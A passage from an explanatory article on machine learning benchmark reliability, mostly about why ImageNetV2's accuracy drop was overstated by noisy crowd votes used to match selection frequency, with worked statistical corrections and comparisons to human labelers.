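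These measurements date from April to July 2024, and developers have since replaced the models involved, so the gaps for particular model families may not apply to their successors. Instead of writing a new test by hand, researchers can write each problem as a small program that produces new numbers every time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues that did this for MATH, a harder mathematics test, and found signs of substantial contamination even in leading models. Such a test never repeats an item, but it only varies the numbers in existing problems, and a model may have memorised the method for each. GSM1k tests a wider range of problems, but it is usable only while it stays out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept it private and promised to publish it by June 2025 or once three independently developed open models reached 95%, whichever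 came first.

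## How noisy annotator votes make a matched test set harder

Luck, tuning and leaked images would all make the original scores too high. Alternatively, the original scores may have been about right and the new images harder. Recht and colleagues tried to avoid harder images by matching the new images to the old ones on selection frequency, the share of workers who accept an image. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the new images were still harder because each selection frequency came from only about ten votes.

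### Matching on selection frequency

Selection frequency is a rough measure of how easily people recognise an image as a member of its class. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with random images from the original test set. The images that all 36 workers accepted clearly show the class, while some that no worker accepted look mislabeled. Because the original images had all won a vote, a fair copy of the test set needs images that would do about as well in a similar vote.

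Recht and colleagues could not apply the old rule because the ImageNet publications do not list the majority that each class required or describe the algorithm that set it in enough detail to rerun it. Even with the old thresholds, workers in 2018 might have voted differently from those of 2010 to 2012. The team therefore relied on the original images they had mixed into the new workers' grids, which gave them votes on at least 20 of these images per class.

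The team matched the images class by class because selection frequencies differ widely between classes. Pictures of African elephants tended to have selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0. Workers often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails, so even the original pictures of nails had much lower values. For each class, the team sorted the original images into five bins (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on) and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures had to come from that bin. When a bin ran out of candidates, the team took images from the next higher one. This affected 0.8% of the images and made the new set slightly easier.

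### Three selection rules and their effect on accuracy

This procedure produced MatchedFrequency. The two easier versions are Threshold0.7, which contains ten images per class with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages, which contains the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 with the same workers.

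| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

All three versions came from the same pool of Flickr candidates and went through a hand review, yet the choice of selection rule changed average top-1 accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the full range of accuracies among the study's neural networks, excluding AlexNet and the small SqueezeNet models. PNASNet lost 10.7 points on MatchedFrequency but gained a point on TopImages.

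The hand review made the drop on MatchedFrequency smaller, so it does not explain the drop. The team later ran a ResNet on every saved draft of the set, and its accuracy was about 4 points higher after the review than before it.

Between neighbouring rows of the table, accuracy changes by about 0.7 points for each hundredth of selection frequency. A new test set therefore has to match the old one's selection frequency closely, since a mismatch of a few hundredths could lower accuracy by several points.

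Classifiers did worse on two of the three versions than on the original images, even though all three versions have a higher average selection frequency and so should be easier by this measure. One of the two is Threshold0.7, whose average is 0.14 above the original's. Recht and colleagues took the results as a sign that classifiers are brittle and have trouble moving from "easy" images to "hard" ones. Another possibility is that the measured selection frequencies of the new images were too high.

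### What ten votes can measure

An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would accept it. Nobody can observe this number, so Recht and colleagues estimated it from the share of about ten workers who accepted the image. If the true frequency is 0.7, an estimate based on ten votes has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 0.14, so estimates of 0.6 and 0.8 are both common. An image that only half of all workers would accept still gets seven or more votes out of ten about 17% of the time.

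The readings are unbiased, which means that if many groups of ten workers judged the same image, the average reading would equal the true frequency. The errors would cancel out over 10,000 images if the team had chosen the images without looking at the readings. They don't cancel out because the team chose images based on their readings, and the likely error in a reading depends on where the image came from.

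The original validation images had already passed a vote years earlier, so most of them are good examples of their class. When one of them gets seven votes out of ten, it may well be a good image that happened to get too few votes. The Flickr candidates were raw search results, and Recht and colleagues expected only about 10% of them to be good enough for the test set. A Flickr image with seven votes is therefore more likely to be a doubtful image whose vote count came out too high. Matching treats the two images as equally good, although the Flickr image is worse on average.

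Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let s be the true selection frequency. For an image from a given source, the probability of each value of s after seeing the reading is

p(s | reading) = p(s) × p(reading | s) / p(reading)

The term p(reading | s) is the chance that an image with true frequency s gets this many votes. It depends only on s and the number of workers, so it is the same for both sources. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term p(s) describes how common images with true frequency s are in the source. This differs between ImageNet and Flickr, so the same reading supports different conclusions about the two images.

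Engstrom and colleagues give an analogy with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times, then matches the piles by picking the coins from pile B that landed heads all ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will do this. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, so they will land heads about five times in the next ten flips. This is an example of regression to the mean.

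Noisy votes could explain a pattern in the first study's results. Recht and colleagues compared old and new images from the same selection-frequency bin and found that classifiers were less accurate on the new ones in every bin, by 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest bins and about 20 points in the middle. If the measured selection frequencies had reflected how hard the images were, accuracy within a bin should have been similar. Recht and colleagues suggested looking at properties such as object size, photo filters and unusual poses. Those may play a part, but noisy votes would also make the new images in a bin harder than the old ones, even if the two sources had no other differences.

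### A worked example

Engstrom and colleagues built a simple model to show how the error depends on the number of workers. They describe the true selection frequencies in each source with a beta distribution, which covers quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b). If an image from a source with this distribution gets k yes votes out of n, its expected true frequency is (a + k)/(a + b + n). This is the share of yes votes the image would have if we added a + b extra votes, a of them yes, to the real ones.

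Suppose that ImageNet's true frequencies follow Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6, and Flickr's follow Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5. Two images, one from each source, both get 7 votes out of 10. Their expected true frequencies are:

ImageNet: (3 + 7)/(5 + 10) = 0.667

Flickr: (2 + 7)/(4 + 10) = 0.643

Both values are below 0.7 because the average image in each source is below 0.7. The matching error is the difference between the two values, 0.024. This error is larger for images with fewer votes. With 3 votes out of 10, the expected values are 0.400 and 0.357, a difference of 0.043.

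To reproduce ImageNet's readings across the whole test set, the team must accept each Flickr image with a probability proportional to the ratio of its reading's frequency in ImageNet to its frequency on Flickr. With these two distributions, that ratio is 2(k + 2)/(n + 4) for an image with k votes from n workers. With ten workers, it is 1.71 for an image with ten votes and 0.29 for an image with none.

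If the true frequencies were known, the correct ratio would be 2s, which is 2 for an image that everyone would accept and 0 for an image that nobody would. So the noisy rule accepts the best images too rarely and the worst ones too often. On average, an image with true frequency s gets ns votes. Putting this in place of k gives an average ratio of

2(ns + 2)/(n + 4) = n/(n + 4) × 2s + 4/(n + 4) × 1

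The first part is the correct ratio, and the second part gives every Flickr image the same chance of being accepted. The matched set is therefore a mixture. A share n/(n + 4) has the intended ImageNet distribution, and the remaining 4/(n + 4) has the distribution of Flickr images before any voting.

| Workers per image | Share with the ImageNet distribution | Share with the Flickr distribution | Mean true frequency of the matched set |
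|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.500 |
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 0.556 |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91% | 9% | 0.591 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

With ten workers per image, the matched set falls short of the target of 0.600 by about 0.03. Forty workers reduce the shortfall to 0.009, and reducing it to 0.001 would take nearly 400. Adding images without adding votes per image would not help, because the size of the test set does not appear in the formula.

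Engstrom and colleagues chose these distributions for convenience, and the real ones have different shapes. The model shows the direction of the error and how it shrinks with more votes, but its numbers are not estimates for ImageNetV2.

### Why the original votes hide the error

Recht and colleagues checked the match and found that the new images averaged 0.73 and the old ones 0.71. These close averages don't establish a match, because the 0.73 came from the same votes used to choose the images. In the worked example, the selection rule forces the readings in the matched set to average exactly 0.600, whatever the number of workers. With ten workers, a fresh set of votes on the same images would average 0.571. Likewise, the recorded flips of the chosen coins are all heads, so no analysis of those flips alone could show that the coins are fair.

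Only the new images have an inflated average reading. Other workers had selected the original images years before, so the 2018 votes played no part in that selection, and the original images' average reading is a fair estimate.

The same check does rule out a large matching error of a simpler kind. The bins are wide, so within the lowest bin, for example, the ImageNet images might cluster near 0.15 and the Flickr images near 0.10. A large error like this would have lowered the new set's average reading, and the check found no such drop.

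### Forty new votes per image

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes on all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set to get an independent measurement. They reused the first study's code and instructions. Each grid contained 10 images from the original validation set, 10 from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr pictures, and 6 pictures from other classes as controls. Forty workers judged each grid, in four batches of ten at different times within one week.

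| | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, about 10 votes per image | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| Remeasurement, 40 votes per image | 85.2% | 80.7% | −4.5 |

The new images had gone from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. The 95% confidence intervals for the remeasured averages are only 0.1 points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference between them. An average taken from fresh votes has no matching bias, however few votes there are per image. Having forty votes per image instead helps to estimate how the true frequencies are spread around the average.

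The acceptance rate for the original images also rose, from 71% to 85.2%, although the images were the same. The voting must have differed in some way, which might also have affected the comparison between the two test sets.

### Pay, screening and other changes

Engstrom and colleagues had made several changes to get better votes. They paid 20 or 23 cents per grid (their paper gives both figures), compared with 10 in the first study. They also admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks, perhaps the most important change in their view. They cite an experiment by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti that tested workers' attention. One question asked whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack, and 16.4% of unscreened workers answered yes. Overall, 33.9% of unscreened workers failed the attention test, compared with 2.6% of workers who met the 95% standard.

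Engstrom and colleagues also made smaller changes. Their grids contained more images from the two test sets, so a typical image was more likely to deserve a vote. They randomized the order of the images for each worker, while the first study had kept it fixed. They also prevented workers from judging the same image more than once. In the first study, 5.6% of the votes came from workers who had done so.

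They answer the concern about confounding by pointing out that workers saw old and new images side by side and did not know which were which. Better pay or stricter screening should therefore affect the votes on both test sets and leave the difference between them about the same. When they repeated the analysis without the votes of careless workers, about 10% of the total, the difference grew only from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

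This answer is convincing about the sign of the difference but less so about its size. If half of the workers selected nothing, every average would be halved, and so would the difference between the two test sets. More attentive workers could therefore have made an existing deficit larger. But turning a deficit into a lead of 2 points would take selection on lucky votes. Carelessness alone would not do it, since careless workers did not know which images were new either.

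A change in the workers' standards is harder to rule out. Workers had approved the original images both in 2010 to 2012 and in 2018, but had approved the new images only in 2018. If the screened workers judged more like the earlier group, for example by being stricter about dog breeds, the new images would have scored lower relative to the original ones for that reason too. Engstrom and colleagues call this kind of bias task shift and say that they cannot correct for it without knowing more about both experiments.

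### Three checks on the first study's votes

Using the first study's votes avoids these problems, because the workers, pay and instructions were the same for every image. Engstrom and colleagues used the votes for three checks.

They first varied the number of votes per image from five to ten, each time reweighting the whole pool of Flickr candidates so that its readings had the same distribution as those of the original test set. Without matching, classifiers were 20.8 points less accurate on the pool than on the original images. Matching with five votes reduced the gap to 14 points, and with ten votes to about 12. If the readings were accurate, the number of votes would make no difference. But the gap was still shrinking at ten votes, so more votes would probably have reduced it further.

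For the second check, they repeated the matching with five of each candidate's votes and set the rest aside. The new sample's average selection frequency was 0.71 on the five votes used for matching, the same as the original images, but 0.69 on the votes set aside. The average from the votes used for selection was 2 to 3 points higher than the true average, even though both sets of votes came from the same workers under the same conditions.

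The third check is the most direct test of the mechanism, because it changes only the source of the images. The mechanism depends on the large number of doubtful images in the Flickr pool, so removing some of them should reduce the bias. Engstrom and colleagues filtered the pool by keeping only images that at least two of four workers had accepted. They then matched images from the full pool and from the filtered pool to the original test set, using five other votes per image in both cases. The average readings of the two sets were within 0.2 points of each other, but accuracy was 62% on the set from the full pool and about 3 points higher on the set from the filtered pool. If the selection frequencies had been exact, the filter would have made no difference, because the matching would have picked equally good images from either pool.

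Together the checks establish that the bias exists in the first study's data and that it lowers accuracy, but they do not establish its size. The second check found a deficit of only about 2 points in average selection frequency, less than half the deficit in the new votes, even though matching on five votes should produce a larger error than matching on ten. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the average is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy, since inattentive workers can shrink the difference between the averages without changing how many classifier errors the bias causes. The effect depends on how the true frequencies are distributed, for example on how many images are truly doubtful.

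Ten votes per image are too few to recover that distribution. With five votes kept aside, one could estimate at most five of its moments (summary figures such as the mean and variance), even with an unlimited number of images, and many distributions share the same five moments. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used the new set of 40 votes per image to estimate the loss in accuracy, and attributed most of the drop on ImageNetV2 to the bias.

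## How much of the ImageNetV2 drop the matching bias explains

Engstrom and colleagues found that the new images had an average selection frequency 4.5 points lower than the originals. This difference alone doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost, because accuracy depends on how many images have each selection frequency, not just on the average. To estimate the loss, they calculated how classifiers would have scored on ImageNetV2 if its images had matched the originals in true selection frequency.

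### The corrected drop and the selection gap

As before, S is the original test set, S′ is ImageNetV2 and D′ is the distribution behind ImageNetV2. Let D* be a reweighted version of D′, in which true selection frequencies are distributed as in the original test set. Drawing an image from D* takes two steps: pick an original image at random, then pick a new image with the same true selection frequency. If A is the accuracy of one fixed classifier, then

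A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D*)] + [A(D*) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first term is the corrected drop, the part that differences in selection frequency cannot explain. The second is the selection gap, which compares the same supply of new images under two sets of weights, so it would be zero if the matching had worked. The third is the sampling error of the new test set.

Engstrom and colleagues treat the sampling error as zero because their confidence intervals for it were at most 0.1 points wide. That seems too narrow, since the usual formula gives an interval of about 0.9 points either way for a classifier with 65% accuracy on 10,000 images. The sampling error is still small compared with a drop of 11.7 points, but it matters more when the corrected drop is only a few points.

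The quantity to estimate is A(D*), the adjusted accuracy:

A(D*) = ∫ g(s) p(s) ds, with s running from 0 to 1

Here g(s) is the classifier's accuracy on new images with true selection frequency s, and p(s) describes how common that frequency is among the original images.

An invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose there are only three kinds of images, which 50%, 80% and 100% of workers would accept, and a classifier is right on 30%, 60% and 80% of the new images of each kind. If the new test set contains the three kinds in the proportions 25%, 30% and 45%, the classifier scores 61.5%. If the proportions in the original set are 10%, 30% and 60%, the adjusted accuracy is

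0.10 × 30% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.60 × 80% = 69%

The selection gap is 7.5 points. If the classifier scored 73% on the original images, its drop was 11.5 points, and subtracting the gap leaves a corrected drop of 4 points.

The calculation takes accuracy at each frequency from the new images. Using the original images instead could give a different split.

Nobody knows the true selection frequency of any image, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the adjusted accuracy in three ways that each handle the noise in the votes differently.

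### Reweighting on the observed votes

The simplest method treats the observed selection frequencies as the true ones. With 40 votes per image, the vote count can range from 0 to 40. For each count, Engstrom and colleagues calculated a classifier's accuracy on the new images with that count, multiplied it by the share of original images with the same count, and added up the results. This raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.0 points on average and reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7.

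The method needs enough images at each vote count to measure accuracy reliably. Ten thousand images seem to be enough, since using only half of them hardly changed the result. The method also provably gives the right answer with unlimited votes per image, under some smoothness conditions.

Some matching bias remains even with 40 votes per image. An original image selected in 30 of 40 votes is still likely to be slightly better than a new image selected equally often, for the same reason as with ten votes. Noise in the votes also makes accuracy appear to depend less on selection frequency than it does. By chance, some good images are rarely selected and some doubtful ones are often selected, which makes the classifier look too accurate on rarely selected images and not accurate enough on often selected ones. Reweighting towards often selected images therefore recovers too little accuracy.

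If this explanation is right, the remaining drop should shrink as the number of votes grows. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the calculation with some of the new votes left out, and it did shrink:

| Method | Average remaining drop (points) | Average correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 | 0 |
| Direct reweighting, 5 votes per image | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Direct reweighting, 10 votes per image | 7.3 | 4.4 |
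| Direct reweighting, 40 votes per image | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Jackknife, 40 votes per image | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Fitted model, 40 votes per image | 3.6 | 8.1 |

### The jackknife

The jackknife is a general method for estimating the bias of a calculation based on a limited sample. Maurice Quenouille and John Tukey developed it in the 1940s and 1950s. The method measures how much the result changes when one observation is left out, and uses that change to predict the result for an unlimited sample.

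Suppose the calculation with all n votes gives the estimate θₙ. Leaving out each vote in turn gives n further estimates, each based on n − 1 votes. If their average is θₙ₋₁, then

estimated bias = (n − 1) × (θₙ₋₁ − θₙ)

and the corrected estimate is θₙ minus this bias. If the bias is exactly proportional to 1/n, the correction removes all of it. To see this, write θₙ = θ + c/n, where θ is the true value. Then θₙ₋₁ − θₙ is c/(n(n − 1)), and multiplying by n − 1 gives c/n, which is exactly the bias in θₙ.

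With 40 votes, the jackknife reduced the average drop from 5.7 to 4.6 points, so the estimated bias was 1.1 points. The jackknife calculates this bias by taking the average change in the drop when one vote is left out, only about 0.03 points, and multiplying it by 39. This also multiplies any noise in the change, so Engstrom and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to check that the jackknife estimates were stable enough.

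A bigger concern is that the bias may not be proportional to 1/n. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the estimates against 1/n, the points lay close to a straight line, but the slope became steeper as the number of votes grew. The averages in the table show the same bend. Going from 5 to 10 votes reduces 1/n by 0.1 and the drop by 1.2 points, while going from 10 to 40 votes reduces 1/n by only 0.075 but the drop by 1.6 points. If the slope keeps getting steeper beyond 40 votes, a straight-line extrapolation underestimates how much further the drop would shrink. The jackknife therefore probably leaves some of the bias in place, in which case the true corrected drop is below 4.6 points.

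### A fitted model of the true frequencies

The third method estimates the distribution of true selection frequencies and uses it instead of the raw votes. It has three steps.

1. *Estimate how the true frequencies are distributed.* Engstrom and colleagues describe the true frequencies in each test set as a mixture of three beta distributions, the family used in the worked example above. Such a mixture has eight adjustable numbers: two for the shape of each distribution and two for their relative sizes. If an image has true frequency s, its number of yes votes out of 40 follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 40 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability s. Combining the two gives a beta-binomial distribution, which predicts how many images should receive each vote count. An algorithm adjusts the eight numbers until the observed counts are as probable as possible.
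2. *Estimate accuracy at each true frequency.* The curve g(s) is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. For any such curve, the model predicts what share of the new images will both receive k votes and be classified correctly:

   share = ∫ g(s) × P(k votes | s) × p′(s) ds

Here p′(s) is the distribution of true frequencies in ImageNetV2 from the first step. The fit picks the curve whose predictions are closest to the observed shares across all 41 vote counts.
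3. *Calculate the adjusted accuracy.* Putting the curve and the original set's distribution into the integral for A(D*) gives each classifier's adjusted accuracy.

The average corrected drop was 3.6 ± 1.5 points, compared with an uncorrected drop of 11.7 ± 1.0 points. The selection gap is therefore 8.1 points, or about 69% of the uncorrected drop. This share ranges from 56% to 82% over the interval for the corrected drop.

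This method avoids extrapolating from 40 votes, but it depends on the chosen families of curves. If three beta distributions cannot reproduce the shape of the real distribution, the estimate will be off. The second step also assumes that, among images with the same true frequency, random variation in the votes is unrelated to whether the classifier is right. That seems reasonable, since classifiers never see the votes.

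Engstrom and colleagues got similar results when they fitted the model with fewer than half of the votes and when they more than quadrupled the number of parameters.

### How reliable the estimate is

All three methods show that the matching bias accounts for at least half of the drop. Even direct reweighting, which probably corrects too little, removes 6.0 of the 11.7 points. But all three use the same votes, so a problem with the voting would make all three wrong. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments would be.

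The correction of 8.1 points is larger than the 4.5-point difference in average selection frequency. If the new set differs only in having more images at lower frequencies, accuracy must rise by about 1.8 points for each point of selection frequency in the range where the two sets differ. Accuracy can't rise this fast over the whole scale, because it would have to climb 180 points between frequencies of 0 and 1. The steep rise must therefore be limited to part of the scale, probably near the top, where most of the images are.

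Forty votes are least informative for images that almost all workers would accept. An image that 99% of workers would accept gets all 40 votes about two-thirds of the time, and one that 98% would accept gets them 45% of the time. The votes barely distinguish the two, so the fitted curves partly determine the result. The last step of the correction, from 4.6 to 3.6 points, therefore deserves more caution than the first six points.

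The uncorrected figure of 11.7 points is also slightly uncertain. Engstrom and colleagues list scores for more than 130 classifiers, whose drops range from 10.4 to 14.8 points and average about 12.7. The two figures may differ because the list covers all 50,000 original images, while the correction covers only those with new votes.

The first study's votes offer a limited check on the size of the correction. Reweighting the Flickr candidates with ten of those votes per image removed 8.6 of the 20.8 points that classifiers lost on them, about twice the 4.4-point correction from reweighting ImageNetV2 with ten of the new votes. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that with unlimited votes, the total correction on the first study's data would also be larger than the 8.1 points they found on their own data. If it were twice as large, it would be 16.2 points and leave a drop of 4.6. The older votes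 are therefore compatible with a corrected drop of about four points, but the doubling is a guess, and ten votes are too few to test it.

### The corrected slope

The correction also lowers the slope of the linear trend, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 among the classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues tested. The points still lie close to a line, but a gain of one point on the original test set now comes with a gain of about one point on the new one.

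The slope falls because the correction helps weaker classifiers more. The average classifier in the study scored about 78% on the original images. From this average and the two slopes, one can work out roughly what the correction does elsewhere on the line:

| Original accuracy | Drop before correction (points) | Drop after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| 78% | 11.7 | 3.6 |
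| 85% | 10.8 | 3.5 |

The correction adds nearly 10 points to the accuracy of a classifier at 65% and about 7 points to that of one at 85%. Weaker classifiers had apparently lost more accuracy on the extra low-frequency images, which made the original line steeper.

Recht and colleagues had taken a slope greater than 1 as evidence against adaptive overfitting. After the correction, the slope on ImageNet is 1.01, which is not distinguishable from 1, so ImageNet no longer provides that evidence.

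The main argument against strong adaptive overfitting still holds, but it is weaker. The slope still isn't clearly below 1, but the interval extends down to 0.92, and at that slope 8% of the gains on the original test set would not carry over. The classifiers in the study range from 63% to 85% original accuracy, so this would be a little under 2 of the 22 points between them. The corrected data are compatible with modest adaptive overfitting, though they do not show any.

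The correction also limits how much tuning could have inflated all scores equally, which would not change the slope. Before the correction, uniform inflation could have explained a drop of about 10 points. After it, the average drop is 3.6 points, or about 5 at the upper end of the interval. The inflation could be larger than that only if the new images were easier than the old ones in some way unrelated to selection frequency.

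On CIFAR-10 the slope remains 1.69. The matching bias could not have caused this steep slope, because the new CIFAR-10 test set did not depend on matching noisy crowd votes, but images that were harder for some other reason could have.

### What could explain the remaining points

The corrected drop still combines two of the causes in the three-term equation of Recht and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues point out that one can split it further:

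A(S) − A(D*) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D*)]

The first part is the adaptivity gap. The second is the effect of any difference between the old and new distributions other than selection frequency, such as the later dates of the photographs. Nobody can separate the two without unused images from D, the distribution behind the original test set, so the 3.6 points could come from either or both.

Some of the remaining drop may also be matching bias, because the binomial formula treats every worker as a random draw from one population, while in practice some workers accept nearly everything and others are strict. Engstrom and colleagues expect these differences to make the votes noisier than their formula allows for. More noise means more matching bias, so accounting for it would probably explain more of the drop, but they did not estimate how much more.

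They also name task shift, a possible change in workers' standards between the two collections. Suppose workers rejected mixed-breed dogs in 2010 to 2012 but accepted them in 2018. Mixed-breed dogs could then enter ImageNetV2 with high selection frequencies and still be harder to classify than the purebred dogs in the original set. Correcting for the 2018 frequencies would not remove this difference. Images with several valid labels or with wrong labels may also contribute to the remaining drop.

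Engstrom and colleagues name two sources of error, and both would make the corrected drop overstate how badly classifiers handle new photographs. Other errors could make the drop too large or too small. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' calculation pools all 1,000 classes, whereas Recht and colleagues matched images class by class. The median original picture of a throne has a selection frequency of 61%, which would be very low for a picture of an African elephant. If the images at a given frequency come from a different mix of classes in each set, reweighting by frequency alone compares unlike images.

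Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of how hard an image is for a classifier. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compared average selection frequency with the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier in each class. Accuracy was generally higher in classes with higher selection frequencies, but there were exceptions. The relationship may be particularly unreliable for closely related classes and for images that show several objects. For instance, crowd workers who can't tell two terrier breeds apart may readily accept either name for a picture, while a classifier has to choose one.

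### A biased test and brittle classifiers

ImageNetV2 contains more low-frequency images than its makers intended, so the 11.7-point drop exaggerates how much accuracy classifiers would lose on a faithful copy of the original test set. The correction reweights the images to account for this, but it doesn't change which ones a classifier gets wrong, so the smaller corrected drop doesn't show that classifiers handle low-frequency images well.

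Engstrom and colleagues accept this, writing that their results support the earlier observation that classifiers are sensitive to selection frequency. They also suggest studying differences in selection frequency as a distribution shift in its own right. They agree with Recht and colleagues on this point but disagree about what the drop implies for ordinary new photographs. Recht and colleagues found the drop alarming because the new images were supposed to be no harder than the old ones. If the new images are harder by the measure the team used to match them, much of that alarm is unwarranted.

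Whether failure on low-frequency images is a fault depends on why workers rejected the images, which selection frequency alone doesn't show. Some workers may reject a chair photographed from behind because they don't recognise it. A classifier that misses it has a weakness, at least compared with the workers who did recognise it. But workers may also reject an image because it doesn't show the labeled object. A classifier that gives another answer may then be right, and training it to agree with the label would make it worse.

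One way to separate them is to test people on the same images. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), a team that included all four makers of ImageNetV2, did this with five trained labelers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. The labelers classified 1,000 original images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it named anything in the picture that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. No labeler's accuracy differed by more than one point between the two sets. On the same scoring, all the classifiers tested lost between 5 and 8 points.

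This result can be consistent with the new images' lower selection frequencies because the two measurements differ. Crowd workers judged 48 small images at a time for a few cents. The labelers had studied the classes for weeks, could consult a guide and 100 example images per class, and spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. Trained people can classify some images that many crowd workers reject. The labelers' scores also benefited from a rule that could give them credit for a correct class other than the official one.

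Shankar and colleagues also report results for the "fast" images, which took the labelers a median of at most 60 seconds each. These were 756 of the original images and 714 of the new ones. Comparing only these images roughly controls for difficulty without relying on crowd votes.

| | Drop on all images (points) | Drop on fast images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| AdvProp, a larger network trained partly on deliberately altered images | 5.3 | 3.6 |
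| FixRes, a network trained on a billion Instagram images | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Five trained labelers | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 1.0 |

The classifiers' drops are one to two points smaller on the fast images, so difficulty for people explains part of the loss under this control too. A drop of about 4 to 7 points remains. These figures can't be compared directly with the corrected 3.6 points because the scoring is different and a 60-second limit is a much cruder control than matching selection frequencies, since images within the limit may still differ in difficulty. The samples are also small. The interval around the 3.9-point drop for FixRes is about 2.4 points either way, though a drop of that size is still hard to explain by chance.

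The FixRes model and one of the human labelers had nearly the same accuracy on the original images, 95.5% and 95.7%, but on the new images FixRes lost 5.9 points and the labeler lost 0.9. High accuracy on the original images therefore doesn't alone explain why people lost less than models.

The human results make it difficult to blame the whole drop on bad images, because someone must be able to recognise a large share of the images that classifiers miss. But these results do not refute the correction. Engstrom and colleagues estimate classifiers' accuracy on a test set with the intended mix of images, while Shankar and colleagues ask whether a sufficiently capable viewer would lose accuracy on the set as it is. A trained person may do equally well on easy and moderately hard images, while a classifier does worse on the harder ones. In that case, adding harder images lowers only the classifier's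 score, so the test is harder than intended and the classifier is also more brittle than a person.

### Responses and later use

The makers of ImageNetV2 do not appear to have published a detailed reply to the correction. The closest thing to one is the emphasis on human performance in their later work. Three of them co-wrote *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions and included ImageNetV2 as an example of a naturally occurring shift. Taori and colleagues chose test sets whose labels people had thoroughly checked, and argue that an ideal classifier should have no substantial accuracy gap on them. For ImageNetV2, they support this with the labelers' equal scores on both sets. They thank Logan Engstrom but do not cite the paper on the matching bias.

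Taori and colleagues measure robustness against a classifier that scores the same on both test sets, so they count the whole drop as a lack of robustness. By this standard, it hardly matters why the selection frequencies are lower. One can accept the correction in full and still want classifiers that do as well as people on the harder images. But the standard is a poor guide to how much of the drop comes from the photographs being new, because a classifier would also fall short of it on a harder selection of the original images.

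The choice of standard affects how we judge attempts to improve classifiers. In the best case that Taori and colleagues highlight, a network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. They call this 1.1-point improvement small, which it is relative to the whole predicted loss. If selection frequency accounts for about 69% of that loss, as it does for the average classifier, only 2.7 points have other causes, and the improvement looks more substantial. This comparison is rough, because the correction may differ for such an accurate network, and the extra training images may have helped mainly on the low-frequency pictures.

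Other researchers quickly adopted the corrected figure. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), a study of how classifiers can adjust to degraded images, notes that the makers of ImageNetV2 attributed the drop to a distribution gap. It then describes noisy selection frequencies as a main source of the drop and gives the corrected drop of 3.6 points alongside the original 11.7.

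The figure of 3.6 points is based on votes that one team collected within a single week, and no independent group appears to have repeated the measurement with new votes. A second team could test the figure by collecting many more votes for the images near the top of the scale, where 40 votes are least informative about the true frequency and the fitted model matters most.

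## Images with several correct labels and images with wrong ones

A photograph labeled "computer mouse" may also show a desk, a keyboard and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. Workers will accept it as a picture of a mouse, so it can have a high selection frequency. But if a classifier predicts "monitor", the prediction is an error under top-1 accuracy. If ImageNetV2 has more images like this than the original test set, or more images with plainly wrong labels, accuracy will be lower on ImageNetV2 even for a classifier that recognises objects equally well in both sets.

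### How labels alone can lower accuracy

Suppose a classifier names a class that really is in the picture for 85% of all images. On images with one valid class, it scores 85%. On images with several valid classes, it names the labeled one 70% of the time and another valid one 15% of the time. If 20% of the original images and 50% of the new ones have several valid classes, its top-1 accuracy is

original: 0.80 × 85% + 0.20 × 70% = 82%

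new: 0.50 × 85% + 0.50 × 70% = 77.5%

Accuracy drops by 4.5 points, although the classifier is no worse at recognising objects. Its multi-label accuracy, which counts any class present in the image as correct, is 85% on both sets. The share of images with several classes differs by 30 points between the sets, and accepting only a single label lowers accuracy on those images by 15 points. Multiplying 30% by 15 points gives the 4.5-point drop.

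A wrong label lowers measured accuracy more per image than having several correct labels does, because a classifier that recognises the object is marked wrong. If the new set had three more wrong labels per hundred images than the original, a classifier that would otherwise be right on 85% of those mislabelled images would lose up to 2.6 percentage points.

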